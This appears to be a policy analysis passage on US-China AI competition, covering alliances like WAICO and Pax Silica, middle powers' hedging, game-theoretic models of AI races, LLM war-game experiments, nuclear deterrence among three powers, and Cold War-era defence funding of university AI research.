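Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. He warned that AI could become a "monopoly" and offered developing countries training and open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO has its headquarters. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists 10 African and 12 Asian states among them, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela.

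Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO is a formal intergovernmental organisation, but it is outside the United Nations, as Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) notes. The summary in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says WAICO's purpose is to promote international cooperation and ensure that AI develops in a safe and fair direction. It mentions no duty to buy Chinese technology, share data or vote with China. The conference that followed the signing produced two action plans, one on development and one on ethics, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). So far WAICO has produced an agreement, a headquarters and these plans, and it is not yet clear what its members will do together.

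| Grouping | Must members help one another? | May they join the other side's groups? |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | Yes, after an armed attack | Not if the commitments conflict |
| Warsaw Pact | Yes, after an armed attack in Europe | No |
| Non-Aligned Movement | No | Not military alliances tied to the superpowers' rivalry |
| American export programme | No | Sellers cannot include Chinese partners; buyers promise nothing in advance |
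| Pax Silica | No | Yes |
| WAICO | China's summary mentions no such duty | Yes |

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*, and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. It borders both Russia and China and has minerals that American industry wants, so it has good reasons to join both groups. This differs from the Cold War, when a state could not have joined both NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

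### The Netherlands and Taiwan: holding a chokepoint

The Netherlands matters to both rivals because of ASML's lithography machines. The United States can press the Dutch government to limit sales, since the machines contain American parts. China, which provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, can offer or withhold business.

The Netherlands has mostly sided with the United States while trying to keep control of its own decisions. In 2024 it took over export licensing for two older models of ASML's chipmaking machines, which the United States had been restricting directly. BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* reports that the Netherlands attended the launch of Pax Silica without signing. The country joined six months later. The delay did it little harm because no other company could replace ASML in the meantime.

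China has shown that it can hurt the Netherlands too, even though the Dutch hold the chip industry's most important machine. In September 2025 the Dutch government took emergency powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, fearing that its owner would move production and know-how to China. Beijing then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finished in its Chinese factory. These were simple parts that cost a few cents each, but European carmakers began to run out of them, and in November the Dutch government suspended its emergency order.

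Taiwan has a bigger chokepoint in TSMC's factories but much less freedom to hedge, because China claims the island and the United States is its main supplier of arms. Washington wants some of those factories in the United States, and in March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion. Each advanced factory there makes the United States less dependent on Taiwan, and perhaps less willing to defend it. Taiwan was an observer at the launch of Pax Silica, and Bean counts it as part of the group but lists it separately from the 24 member countries.

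### The Gulf states: buying from both sides

The United Arab Emirates has money and cheap energy for data centres but needs foreign chips. In 2021 it suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighters, partly because Washington wanted it to remove the Chinese company Huawei from its phone networks. It had just ordered 80 fighters from France, so it could refuse. It was less able to refuse when it needed AI chips, and the Emirati company G42 removed its Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese holdings before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

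The two decisions fit the rule for replacing a supplier that might cut a state off, with one cost added. The first supplier may punish the state for using a second one, by an amount *D*. With *p* as the chance of a cut-off, *L* as the loss from it and *K* as the extra cost of the second supplier, hedging pays when

*pL* > *K* + *D*.

Suppose a state would lose $100 billion if its supplier cut it off, the chance of a cut-off is 20%, and hedging would cost an extra $5 billion. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the state should hedge if the punishment for hedging would cost it $5 billion, but not if it would cost $50 billion. The UAE could bear American displeasure over phone networks, but losing Nvidia's chips would have ended its plans for AI, because China could not supply enough good ones.

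The UAE joined Pax Silica in early 2026 and was one of the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration as an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. A headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East links an easing of chip restrictions on the UAE to the country's support in the conflict with Iran. This exchange of military help for technology was closer to an ordinary alliance bargain than to anything in the Pax Silica texts.

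The UAE still mixes suppliers where it can. In 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model that they built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen and ran on American chips. Later versions used the university's own base model. Saudi Arabia has similarly run DeepSeek's model in a data centre belonging to its state oil company while negotiating with Washington for Nvidia chips.

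### India and France: building their own

India was a founder of the Non-Aligned Movement and still avoids committing to one bloc. In 2024 its government approved about $1.2 billion for a national AI programme that rents chips, most of them from Nvidia, to Indian developers at subsidised prices. India has banned TikTok and hundreds of other Chinese apps since a border clash in 2020, yet in January 2025 its technology minister said the country would host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers. The weights were public, so India could use the model without sending data to China.

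India joined Pax Silica in February 2026. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026), some observers call the group a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. If they are right, joining was partly a way to avoid being shut out. Washington has other ways to press India, and in 2025 it doubled its tariffs on Indian goods to 50% over India's purchases of Russian oil. China slowed exports of rare-earth magnets and tunnelling machines to India the same year. India's large market and many engineers give both rivals a reason not to push too hard.

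France has a stronger AI company in Mistral, whose largest shareholder is ASML, but Mistral too depends on Nvidia. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) compares such efforts at "sovereign AI" with the nuclear arsenals that France, Britain, India and others built during the Cold War, which did not end the dominance of the two superpowers.

They did give their owners more room to disagree, as de Gaulle showed in 1966. Similarly, a country with an adequate AI model of its own can refuse the worst terms for a foreign one. But a national model needs new chips every few years, whereas a finished bomb needed no further supplies from abroad to be useful. French independence in AI therefore lasts only as long as France can keep importing chips.

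In June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave these countries a reason to continue. According to Al Majalla, it briefly barred foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Governments that had thought a cut-off unlikely had to raise their estimate of its probability.

### "Democratic" and "authoritarian" AI

Under President Biden, American technology policy promoted democracy abroad, much as American policy had in the Cold War. The White House's *Advancing Technology for Democracy at Home and Abroad* (2023) promised up to $16 million through the government's aid agency, USAID, to strengthen the integrity of information abroad. The State Department's *US International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) proposed "digital solidarity" among those who use technology in ways that respect rights.

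Trump's government has since closed USAID, and the Pax Silica Declaration does not mention democracy. Its signatories include Qatar and the UAE, which are monarchies, and Kazakhstan, which has never held an election that Western observers considered free and fair. American officials still speak of values, and William Kimmitt, who heads the International Trade Administration, said that the export programme would help build global AI on "American technology, standards, and values". But a buyer does not have to hold fair elections to qualify, and the call for proposals devotes more space to cybersecurity standards than to how a government may use the system.

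China does not ask its partners to adopt one-party rule either. WAICO's founders include Brazil and Indonesia, both large democracies. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents the organisation as a response to developing countries that want a share of the technology. Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that AI should not be a "solo performance" by one country. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a briefing on Chinese policy, contrasts a Chinese path of openness and development with an American one of export controls. In this account, the rivals disagree about who may have AI rather than how to govern a country.

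*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, makes the same complaint about the ten signatories, calling them an "exclusive small circle". The complaint has some merit, though China's own controls on rare earths are inconsistent with it.

This contest of ideas is real but weaker than the one between communism and capitalism. China requires public AI services at home to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese companies sell surveillance systems to many governments. Cheap facial recognition can help an authoritarian ruler stay in power whether or not he shares the Chinese Communist Party's ideology. American companies have also sold surveillance technology to authoritarian governments, so the exports are hard to sort into two political camps.

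### Chinese open-weight models as influence

Chinese developers have reached many countries by publishing their models' weights. A ministry or a small company can download Kimi or an older Qwen model for free, adapt it to a local language and run it on its own machines. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing research institute, argues that this openness can counter an American attempt at dominance, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). Gao often speaks up for Beijing but does not set its policy. The companies also have their own commercial reasons for openness, since a free model attracts developers who might not trust or be able to afford an unfamiliar Chinese service.

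Some political content comes with a model's weights. CAISI, the American testing body, found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. CAISI itself decided which narratives counted as misleading, but it would be surprising if models trained under Chinese content rules showed no trace of those rules.

But users can remove much of the censorship built into a model like DeepSeek's R1. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a retrained version that answered questions about topics such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Soviet officials could hardly have let foreigners revise Soviet doctrine in this way before adopting it.

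Open weights also give China less power over users than American companies' services give the United States. Washington could within hours stop foreigners from using Fable 5, which runs on computers that Anthropic controls, but Beijing cannot recall a file that people have already copied. It could withhold the next version, and in July Chinese officials were reportedly considering limits on foreigners' access to some advanced AI. Models lose value quickly as better ones appear, so losing access to new versions would matter more over a year or two.

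The American export rules forbid including Chinese open-weight models in an approved package. But unless the sales contract prohibits it, a customer can buy the package and later download a Chinese model such as Kimi onto the same chips. A government could then depend on the United States for hardware and on China for software, a mixture that had no real equivalent in the Cold War.

### Are other states being forced to choose?

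Al Majalla argues that countries increasingly have to choose between American and Chinese technology. A few years ago they could combine parts from both freely, but Washington now links access to its technology to trade and security, and each rival tries to keep its best work from the other. G42's break with Huawei is the clearest example. The licensing of chips for five more countries in November 2026 also supports the argument, because their governments now have to police local companies for Washington or risk losing supplies.

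Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist whose view Al Majalla also reports, replies that middle powers can avoid joining a camp. She counts all rich and middle-income countries except the two rivals as middle powers. Kazakhstan's double membership supports her view, as does the Gulf states' use of Chinese models on American chips. Washington's choice of the five countries supports it too. Two of them, Brazil and Indonesia, had helped to found WAICO, but Singapore, which had helped to found Pax Silica, got the same treatment. The Commerce Department was reacting to the risk of smuggling and does not seem to have been punishing anyone for joining a Chinese organisation.

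Both sides of this argument are right, but about different layers of the technology. A state that wants the best chips in large numbers has to accept American conditions, since China has few to spare. It can freely use American and Chinese models together, and it can keep Chinese phone networks if it is willing to have a dispute with the United States. If Huawei began to export good chips in quantity, the pressure to choose could ease, because the UAE would have an alternative. The pressure could also grow, because both rivals would then have chips to withhold.

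Even a state that avoids taking sides is only choosing between American and Chinese suppliers. Vashistha (2026) objects in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how the two countries build, test and govern AI. Poorer states have the least say, because they lack the assets that make it possible to refuse to choose, such as the Netherlands' chipmaking machines, the UAE's money and India's market.

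## How more than two powers change the incentives

States that avoid choosing between the United States and China may also become competitors or obstacles. The game theory and most of the deterrence arguments in earlier sections assume two players, so they leave these states out. How much that matters depends on how many powers there are in AI, and that number differs from one part of the field to another.

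### Counting the powers in AI

Political scientists have a formula for counting parties of unequal size, and it works for states too. If *sᵢ* is each state's share of some resource, the effective number of powers is

*N* = 1 / Σ *sᵢ*².

Two equal states give 2. If one has 90% and the other 10%, *N* is only 1.2.

Measured by models, there are about two AI powers. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the *AI Index*, counts 50 notable American models from 2025, 30 Chinese and five South Korean, which gives an *N* of 2.1. (The institute's web summary lists 59 American and 35 Chinese models, almost the same ratio.) Notable models are a wider group than frontier models, for which *N* is closer to one because the United States has led since 2023. No third country is close. Al Majalla reports that American companies spent an estimated $471 billion on AI between 2013 and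 2024 and Chinese companies $119 billion, while Britain, in third place, spent $28 billion.

Compute is distributed more unevenly. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That gives an *N* of 1.8 or 1.9, depending on how other countries divide the rest.

A country with a tiny share of chip supply may make the one part that nobody can replace, so a better measure than shares is the number of states that could seriously disrupt the production of leading chips. There are at least six: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and China, whose refined minerals the others need. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and examine the positions of 47 countries and territories. They warn that a position does not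 by itself give a government control. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions, but only one is on Swiss soil, while Vietnam has four positions on its territory and one held by its own firms.

A state that can hurt others can still be vulnerable itself. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in chip supplies, and that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

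Governments publish too little about military AI for a good count of military AI powers. One rough measure is the number of states known to have used AI in combat to find targets or guide weapons. The United States, Israel, Russia and Ukraine all have. This measure omits China, which last fought a major war in 1979, though nearly all analysts would consider it a military power.

For rule-making, it is useful to count the governments with binding AI laws that foreign companies must obey to sell in their markets. The European Union, China and South Korea have such laws. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* notes that the first prohibitions in the EU's AI Act took effect in 2025, while the United States moved towards deregulation.

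| Field | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Effective number of powers, by notable models of 2025 | 2.1 |
| Compute | Effective number of powers, by share since 2022 | 1.8–1.9 |
| Chip supply | States that could seriously disrupt production | At least 6 |
| Military use | States known to have used AI in combat | At least 4 |
| Rule-making | Governments with binding AI laws for foreign sellers | At least 3 |

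Competition over AI is therefore bipolar only in the contest to build the best models, if at all, and multipolar in much of what surrounds that contest. A two-sided race can take place in a multipolar world. Al Majalla points out that Britain and Germany ran a naval race before 1914, when there were several great powers.

### Companies as powers

In 2021 the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that the largest technology companies had become geopolitical actors in their own right. Ownership of compute gives this some support. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which made up about a third of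 China's compute by Epoch AI's median estimate.

It is misleading to count companies as powers alongside states, because they have no armed forces to resist their own governments' orders. Companies do sometimes make decisions that normally belong to governments. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend SpaceX's satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. But a company is much weaker against its own government. The US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models in June 2026, and the Chinese government kept Chinese companies from taking delivery of chips they wanted.

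AI companies still largely set the pace of development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Other leaders of American AI companies, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, soon supported him.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when companies would do this without government intervention. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development between zero and one, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can last when it is in between.

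Suppose two firms are level with each other and with safety research. They both do better by pacing together than by racing together when

*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

Here *λ* is a kind of average of the yearly risk from racing, and *α* − *β* is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If profits would grow by 4% a year and safety research moves at half of full speed, the threshold is a 2% risk of disaster each year. Below that, both firms are better off racing, because they count only their lost profits. A government that also counted its citizens' lives should prefer to slow down at a much lower risk, so whether the players are firms or governments can matter as much as how many there are.

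### Waltz against Deutsch and Singer

Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1960s over whether more powers make the world more dangerous. In 1964 the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz claimed that a world with two powers was more stable. He reasoned that each superpower knows who its main rival is, watches it everywhere and cannot hope that another state will deal with it. Each is also so much stronger than its allies that losing one changes little, so it does not have to follow an ally into a war. Waltz later wrote that the typical danger with two powers is overreaction, and with several it is miscalculation.

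Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued the opposite in the same year. If *n* states divide their attention equally among their rivals, each rival gets a share of 1/(*n* − 1), so a state with one rival gives it full attention, while a state with four gives each a quarter. Deutsch and Singer thought a quarrel was less likely to become a war when it took up less of each state's attention. States that oppose each other on one issue may need each other on another. A state also need not match the whole of a rival's arms increase when part of it is aimed at a third state. Deutsch and Singer conceded that a system of several powers tends to break down eventually, but expected a tight two-bloc system to be less stable.

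History does not settle the dispute. Several great powers kept the peace among themselves from 1815 until the Crimean War, but stumbled into war in 1914. The Cold War is the main modern case with two powers, and nuclear weapons may explain its outcome better than their number does.

Deutsch and Singer's reasoning fits some military uses of AI. If half of China's new drones are meant for use against India, the United States has less reason to match them all. The reasoning fits a race to superintelligence badly, because a state that wants to be first must beat its fastest rival, even if that rival is more worried about someone else. In that race, more competitors add to the pressure on each state without reducing the pressure from any one rival. Waltz's point about uncertainty also applies more strongly to software than it did to missiles, because a government that struggles to judge one rival's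 secret models would struggle more with four.

### Passing the cost on and being dragged in

Waltz argued that two powers cannot engage in what scholars call buck-passing, or leaving the work of stopping a threat to somebody else. In the 1930s, when there were several powers, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that others would stop Germany.

Research on controlling AI invites the same behaviour, because its published results help everyone. Suppose the research is worth twice its cost to each state, and one state paying is enough. Each would like another to pay. If they cannot agree on who should, the stable outcome in which all behave alike is for each to refuse with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between paying and waiting. With *n* states, the chance that nobody pays is

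(1/2)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

If one state's testing of AI models would benefit every state, each may wait for another to pay for it. In the volunteer's dilemma, a standard model of this situation, the chance that no state pays when testing costs half of what each state gains is 25% with two states and 42% with five. A state with far more at stake might pay anyway, so the problem is smaller when the powers are unequal. Britain already pays for its AI Security Institute to test American and Chinese models, and governments without such an institute can read what it publishes. Those governments may not be deliberately leaving the work to Britain, since most would find it hard to recruit the staff.

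The opposite danger is that an ally drags a state into a war, as Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia drew in Germany in 1914. If an AI-controlled Philippine patrol boat fired on a Chinese coastguard ship by mistake in the South China Sea, the United States, which has a defence treaty with the Philippines, might have to support its ally before anyone knew what had gone wrong.

Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder argued in 1990 that leaders rush to help an ally that might otherwise fall quickly if they think attack has the advantage, but let others do the fighting if they think defence does. By this reasoning, AI that favoured fast attacks would tie allies more closely together, and AI that favoured defence would encourage them to wait.

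### The two-state game with more players

In the earlier game, with racing alone worth 3, restraint paid if the rival restrained with a probability above 2/3. Now suppose there are several rivals, and that one racer among them does as much damage as a single rival did before. Restraint then pays only if the chance that all of them restrain is above 2/3. If each of *n* − 1 rivals restrains independently with probability *q*, the condition is

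*q*^(*n* − 1) > 2/3.

| States | Pairs to monitor | Chance that all rivals restrain, at 90% each | Confidence needed in each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 90% | 67% |
| 3 | 3 | 81% | 82% |
| 4 | 6 | 73% | 87% |
| 5 | 10 | 66% | 90.4% |

A state that is 90% confident its only rival will hold back should hold back too. If it has four rivals and is just as confident about each one, it should race. Checking on the others also becomes harder, because going from two states to five raises the number of pairs from one to ten. A joint inspectorate would help, since each state could report to one body instead of inspecting four others.

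The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rivals choose independently. If all four had joined the same treaty and would keep or break it together, the chance that all restrain would stay at 90%. Even imitation makes joint restraint more likely, because rivals that tend to race together also tend to hold back together. American companies' choices are linked, for example, since one order from Washington could slow them all.

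The calculation also assumes that a small state that races is as dangerous as a large one. Suppose instead that there are one large rival and three small ones, each with a 90% chance of restraint, and that a small state that races has only a 20% chance of getting far enough to matter. Each small rival adds a risk of 2%, and the chance that nothing goes wrong is 0.9 × 0.98³, or about 85%, so restraint is again the better choice. Roussel and colleagues make a similar assumption when they model only two states. They accept that the world has more powers but argue that the compute and talent needed for superintelligence are extremely concentrated.

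The figures on compute support them for now. But a small state would become a more serious racer if new methods reduced the number of chips it needed, or if it could start from a published model already close to the frontier. The game also has fixed payoffs, and everyone chooses once, at the same time, whereas real governments can watch what others do and change course.

### Racing to the Precipice

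The best-known model of a race with many players, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

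A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. A large *μ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

In the simplest case no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth *se*, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is a greater chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so it equals *ε*/*n*. The two balance at

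*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. More teams make each one less careful because each is less likely to win, and a team that loses never has to live with its own shortcuts.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

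| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, less enmity lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. More teams usually raise the risk, but they lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* at 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

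Information can increase the risk because a team that sees a close rival has a reason to cut corners. The risk is lowest, or tied for lowest, when no team knows any team's capability, even its own. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* (the importance of skill relative to risk-taking) at 1, the risk is 42% if both teams know both capabilities and 56% if each knows only its own.

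Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their model, a firm can hide its progress before releasing it. The longer it can hide, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, so pacing becomes harder to sustain. The results differ mainly because each team in Armstrong and his co-authors' model chooses only once and can't respond to a rival's choice, so information can't help enforce restraint. The United States and China watch each other continuously, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to them. However, it has only two players, so it cannot show whether openness would work as well among five.

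The older model also gives every team the same chance of being strong. When everyone can see that one team is far ahead, that team takes full precautions, because its nearest rival cannot catch up even by skipping them. Five evenly matched competitors would be more dangerous than one leader with four others far behind, and today's distribution of compute looks more like the second case.

### Language models playing the game

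Some researchers have had AI models play the states, since no one can rerun history with a different number of great powers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In each round every player either attacked or did nothing, and the first attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking alone and worst by being attacked while doing nothing.

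War broke out in 65% of the two-player games and 81.3% of the three-player games. More than one player attacked in 78.5% of the three-player wars, compared with 51.9% of the two-player ones. Letting two players exchange messages reduced the war rate to 42.5%, and telling them that the game would last exactly ten rounds raised it to 100%.

Adding a third player raises the war rate partly because three players have more chances to attack than two. If each model had attacked as readily as it did against one opponent, the war rate would have risen to about 71%. The actual rate was ten points higher, which suggests that the models also became more aggressive. Most of the added aggression came from Anthropic's Sonnet, which never went to war in the basic two-player game but did so in 30% of three-player games.

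*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) found no such steady effect in a game closer to an AI race. Players chose to develop AI safely, at a speed of 1, or unsafely, at 1.5. The player in front at the end won a prize, but its risk of losing everything rose with how often it had chosen the unsafe option. One small OpenAI model chose the unsafe option 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. Another model's rate stayed between 84% and 87%. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so even these differences may have other causes.

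The same team tested whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Stronger models would probably do better, but the team did not give this full test to the models in the larger races. Telling the stronger models to be risk-takers instead of cautious raised their share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas a test of risk appetite barely predicted how 341 human players played.

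These experiments are weak evidence about states, as Chupilkin accepts. A state has ministries, generals and voters who disagree, and it cannot start over after a war. Language models were also trained on text about the theories that the experiments are supposed to test, so a model that repeats Waltz's reasoning does not confirm it. One of Google's models, for example, produced a plan to use "backward induction", a standard method from game theory, and then attacked for the reason that textbooks give. The results are more relevant to how AI systems might behave if governments used them as advisers in a crisis, although even there a change of wording could matter more than the number of countries involved.

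### Deterrence among three nuclear powers

Russia has about as many nuclear warheads as the United States, and China is expanding its smaller arsenal, so nuclear deterrence is coming to involve three large arsenals instead of two.

Among three states, parity becomes impossible if each fears that the other two will combine. Suppose their arsenals are *a*, *b* and *c*, and each state wants at least as many weapons as its rivals have together. Then *a* ≥ *b* + *c*, *b* ≥ *a* + *c* and *c* ≥ *a* + *b*. Adding these inequalities gives *a* + *b* + *c* ≥ 2(*a* + *b* + *c*), which cannot hold unless all three arsenals are zero, so states that pursued this aim would keep building forever.

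A state can deter a rival without matching its arsenal, so three states with well-hidden nuclear forces could all be safe. But if 200 surviving warheads would deter one rival, a government that fears fighting two at once may want 400, and each rival then faces twice the force it expected.

AI could make this worse because a tool that a state builds against one rival often works against the other. American software that found China's mobile missile launchers could probably find Russia's too, so Russia might respond to a programme aimed at China. A third power also makes blame harder to assign. If hackers entered an American early-warning network during a crisis with China, the United States might not know whether they were Chinese or Russian, and Russia could have reasons not to correct a wrong guess.

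A third power can also restrain the others. If two states destroyed each other's forces, the third would be dominant, so both have a reason to avoid war.

More rivals could also strengthen the threat to sabotage a bid for superintelligence. In the earlier example, one rival had a 34% chance of stopping such a project. Two rivals acting independently would have a 56% chance, and four would have an 81% chance. Even 81% is below the 90% needed in the example, and these figures assume that no rival relies on the others to act. Having more rivals also means that more governments could attack over a false alarm.

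Agreements are harder to reach among three powers than between two. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. China was never part of it and has argued that countries with much larger arsenals should reduce them first. An AI agreement between the United States and China would leave out Russia, which has far less compute but could still connect a mediocre AI to its very large nuclear arsenal.

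### How smaller wars feed the competition

Smaller states can affect the contest without building any advanced AI, by fighting wars that draw in the great powers or show them which weapons work. Kempkey and colleagues describe the direct route to a great-power war as a chain:

risk = rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers join opposite sides × chance of escalation × chance that attempts to calm it fail.

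Because the terms multiply, a change in one can greatly change the risk. As an illustration with invented percentages, suppose there are 61 wars a year, as in 2024, and great powers back opposite sides in 10% of them, 5% of those escalate, and diplomacy fails in 10% of the cases that escalate. That gives about 0.03 great-power wars a year. If AI shortened the time for decisions so much that diplomacy failed in 20% of cases, the risk would double. Kempkey and colleagues give no percentages. They judge only whether AI is likely to raise or lower each term, and they warn readers not to assume that the effects are large.

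They think AI threatens the habits that contained proxy wars in the past. During the Cold War a superpower could restrain an ally or deny involvement, and leaders often had hours to decide. Autonomous weapons may leave leaders less time and make involvement harder to deny. They say no proxy war grew into a great-power war during the Cold War, and they credit crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded. That count is too low if China was already a great power in 1950, because Chinese and American armies fought each other in Korea for more than two years.

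Their present-day examples include Sudan, where six outside states are involved, and India and Pakistan, which they say have great-power patrons on opposite sides for the first time. The claim about India and Pakistan is doubtful, and the danger, though real, is older than AI. In the war of 1971, the Soviet Union backed India, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal in support of Pakistan.

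The link to competition over AI is clearer in weapons testing. Armies at war collect data that others lack. By late 2024 one Ukrainian system had stored about two million hours of drone video, which developers can use to train models that recognise targets. Knowledge then spreads to states that are not fighting. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge, according to Kempkey and colleagues. When a new weapon succeeds in such a war, the great powers have a reason to buy it or find a defence against it, even if neither had planned to.

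Armed groups learn from wars too. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, and Ukrainian investigators later looked into reports that cartel members had joined a foreign volunteer unit to learn to fly drones. So far the groups have gained human skill rather than AI. Their access to better AI depends partly on how soon open-weight models become capable enough to be dangerous. The United States and China influence that timing whenever one of their companies publishes a model.

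## Universities and laboratories in national AI programmes

States that want better AI need skilled people as well as chips, and most of those people train at universities. Governments can tie university research to their aims in several ways.

| Tie | What the state provides | What it can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Money for research that the university mostly designs | Work in a field the state has chosen |
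| Contract | Payment for a specified result | A finished system, study or design |
| Shared computing | Time on the state's machines | Control over who uses them and for what |
| Joint laboratory | Staff, money or premises | Early knowledge of results, and places for its own people |
| Training | Fellowships and student places | Recruits for its laboratories and agencies |
| Direction of an institute | Core funding | A change in what the whole institute studies |

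Grants usually leave researchers more freedom than contracts do, but much depends on the terms. The American military funded AI research on very loose terms in the 1960s and tightened them in the 1970s.

### How defence money built American AI research

The field of AI began with a civilian project, a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The Rockefeller Foundation paid $7,500 towards it, and companies paid for their own researchers to attend, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American government support for computing. But the US Air Force was already funding related work, including nearly all of the Logic Theorist, a program by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that proved theorems in logic.

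John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project at MIT in 1957 through a spoken agreement with the head of a military-funded electronics laboratory. He gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and they agreed to supervise some of his mathematics students.

The scale of funding changed in 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for computing. Its first head, J. C. R. Licklider, thought AI was essential to better systems for commanding troops. ARPA concentrated its money on MIT, Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon University) and Stanford, where John McCarthy moved in 1963. One MIT project, which had few specific objectives, received $2.3 million a year and spent about a third of it on AI. A larger allocation in 1965 let Stanford improve its computers and start five AI projects. ARPA also paid to train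 graduate students, many of whom took AI research to other universities.

### The Mansfield Amendment and the campus protests

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield that limited the military's role in academic science. It allowed the Defense Department to fund only research with a "direct and apparent" connection to a specific military function. A year later, Congress softened the wording to require only a potential connection.

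The National Research Council found that ARPA's AI money for the three universities hardly fell, but that the agency demanded more interim reports and more tangible results. The amendment was one reason. Another was that, also in 1969, a new head of the computing office gave AI its own budget line, which attracted more scrutiny. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical report on AI for a British research council, and an American panel raised similar doubts. ARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), where a mobile robot called Shakey had been built.

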